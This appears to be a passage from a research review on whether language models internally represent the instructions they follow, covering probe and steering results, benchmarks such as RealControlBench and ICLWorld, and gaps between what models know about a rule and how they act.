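Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?*, looked for a direction that predicts whether a response will comply with an instruction. Their probes transferred to new tasks with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.88. For example, a probe trained on requests to write a letter without a certain word might also work on requests to write a biography without it. On new types of instruction, such as using a word a set number of times, the AUROC was only 0.50 to 0.56, about as good as guessing, so this is not a general direction for following instructions.

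When Heo and colleagues steered along the direction, the share of responses that complied rose by 2 to 6 percentage points, more than with random changes, and the responses did not get worse. The gain may be somewhat overstated because they computed the direction from the full dataset.

They also found that the direction was more closely related to the phrasing of the prompt than to the difficulty of the task or instruction. A model may obey one wording of a rule more reliably than another, and a direction that separates effective wordings from ineffective ones would predict compliance without representing the rule. Steering along it might then work much like rewording the prompt. A companion study, *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* (Heo, 2025), found that models' internal states helped somewhat in estimating whether a response had followed its instructions, but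 remained inadequate in more complex cases.

A better way to isolate the rule is to remove the instruction from the prompt. The benchmark *RealControlBench* (October 2026) computes directions from pairs of prompts that differ only in one instruction, such as to write in lower case or avoid certain punctuation. It then steers the model on new questions that contain no such instruction. If the response obeys the missing rule, the direction is enough to produce the behaviour and does not just reflect how well someone phrased the request. Even then, the direction might produce lower-case text without representing a rule about case.

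A model can fail to act on information even when a probe reads it very well. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a probe on Qwen2.5-7B separated hazardous medical cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model's written answers flagged only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper describes this as a gap of 53 percentage points between knowledge and action, which is misleading because it subtracts a hit rate from an AUROC, and the two measure different things. A second result is more relevant to action. The model's activations differed between hazards it flagged and hazards it missed, with an AUROC of 0.814, though this is only a correlation, like the result for compliance.

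Current agents can also know a rule but fail to carry it out. The benchmark *ICLWorld* (November 2026) gives agents a rule and a task to perform on a computer or with a robot. On a set of tasks where a video conveyed the rule, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 97.3% of the questions about computer-use rules before acting, but succeeded in only 57.7% of the runs. For robots, the figures were 98.0% and 19.6%. Some of these failures may not be failures to obey the rule, since a robot can understand which cup to move and still drop it.

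*ICLWorld* also tests each task under three rules, which helps reveal when an agent succeeds by habit. Depending on the rule, GPT-6 Astra solved between 48.6% and 75.7% of the computer tasks, but it solved only 37.8% under all three. These tests measure only behaviour, so they do not show whether the agent's representation of the rule weakened as it worked or remained intact without guiding its actions.
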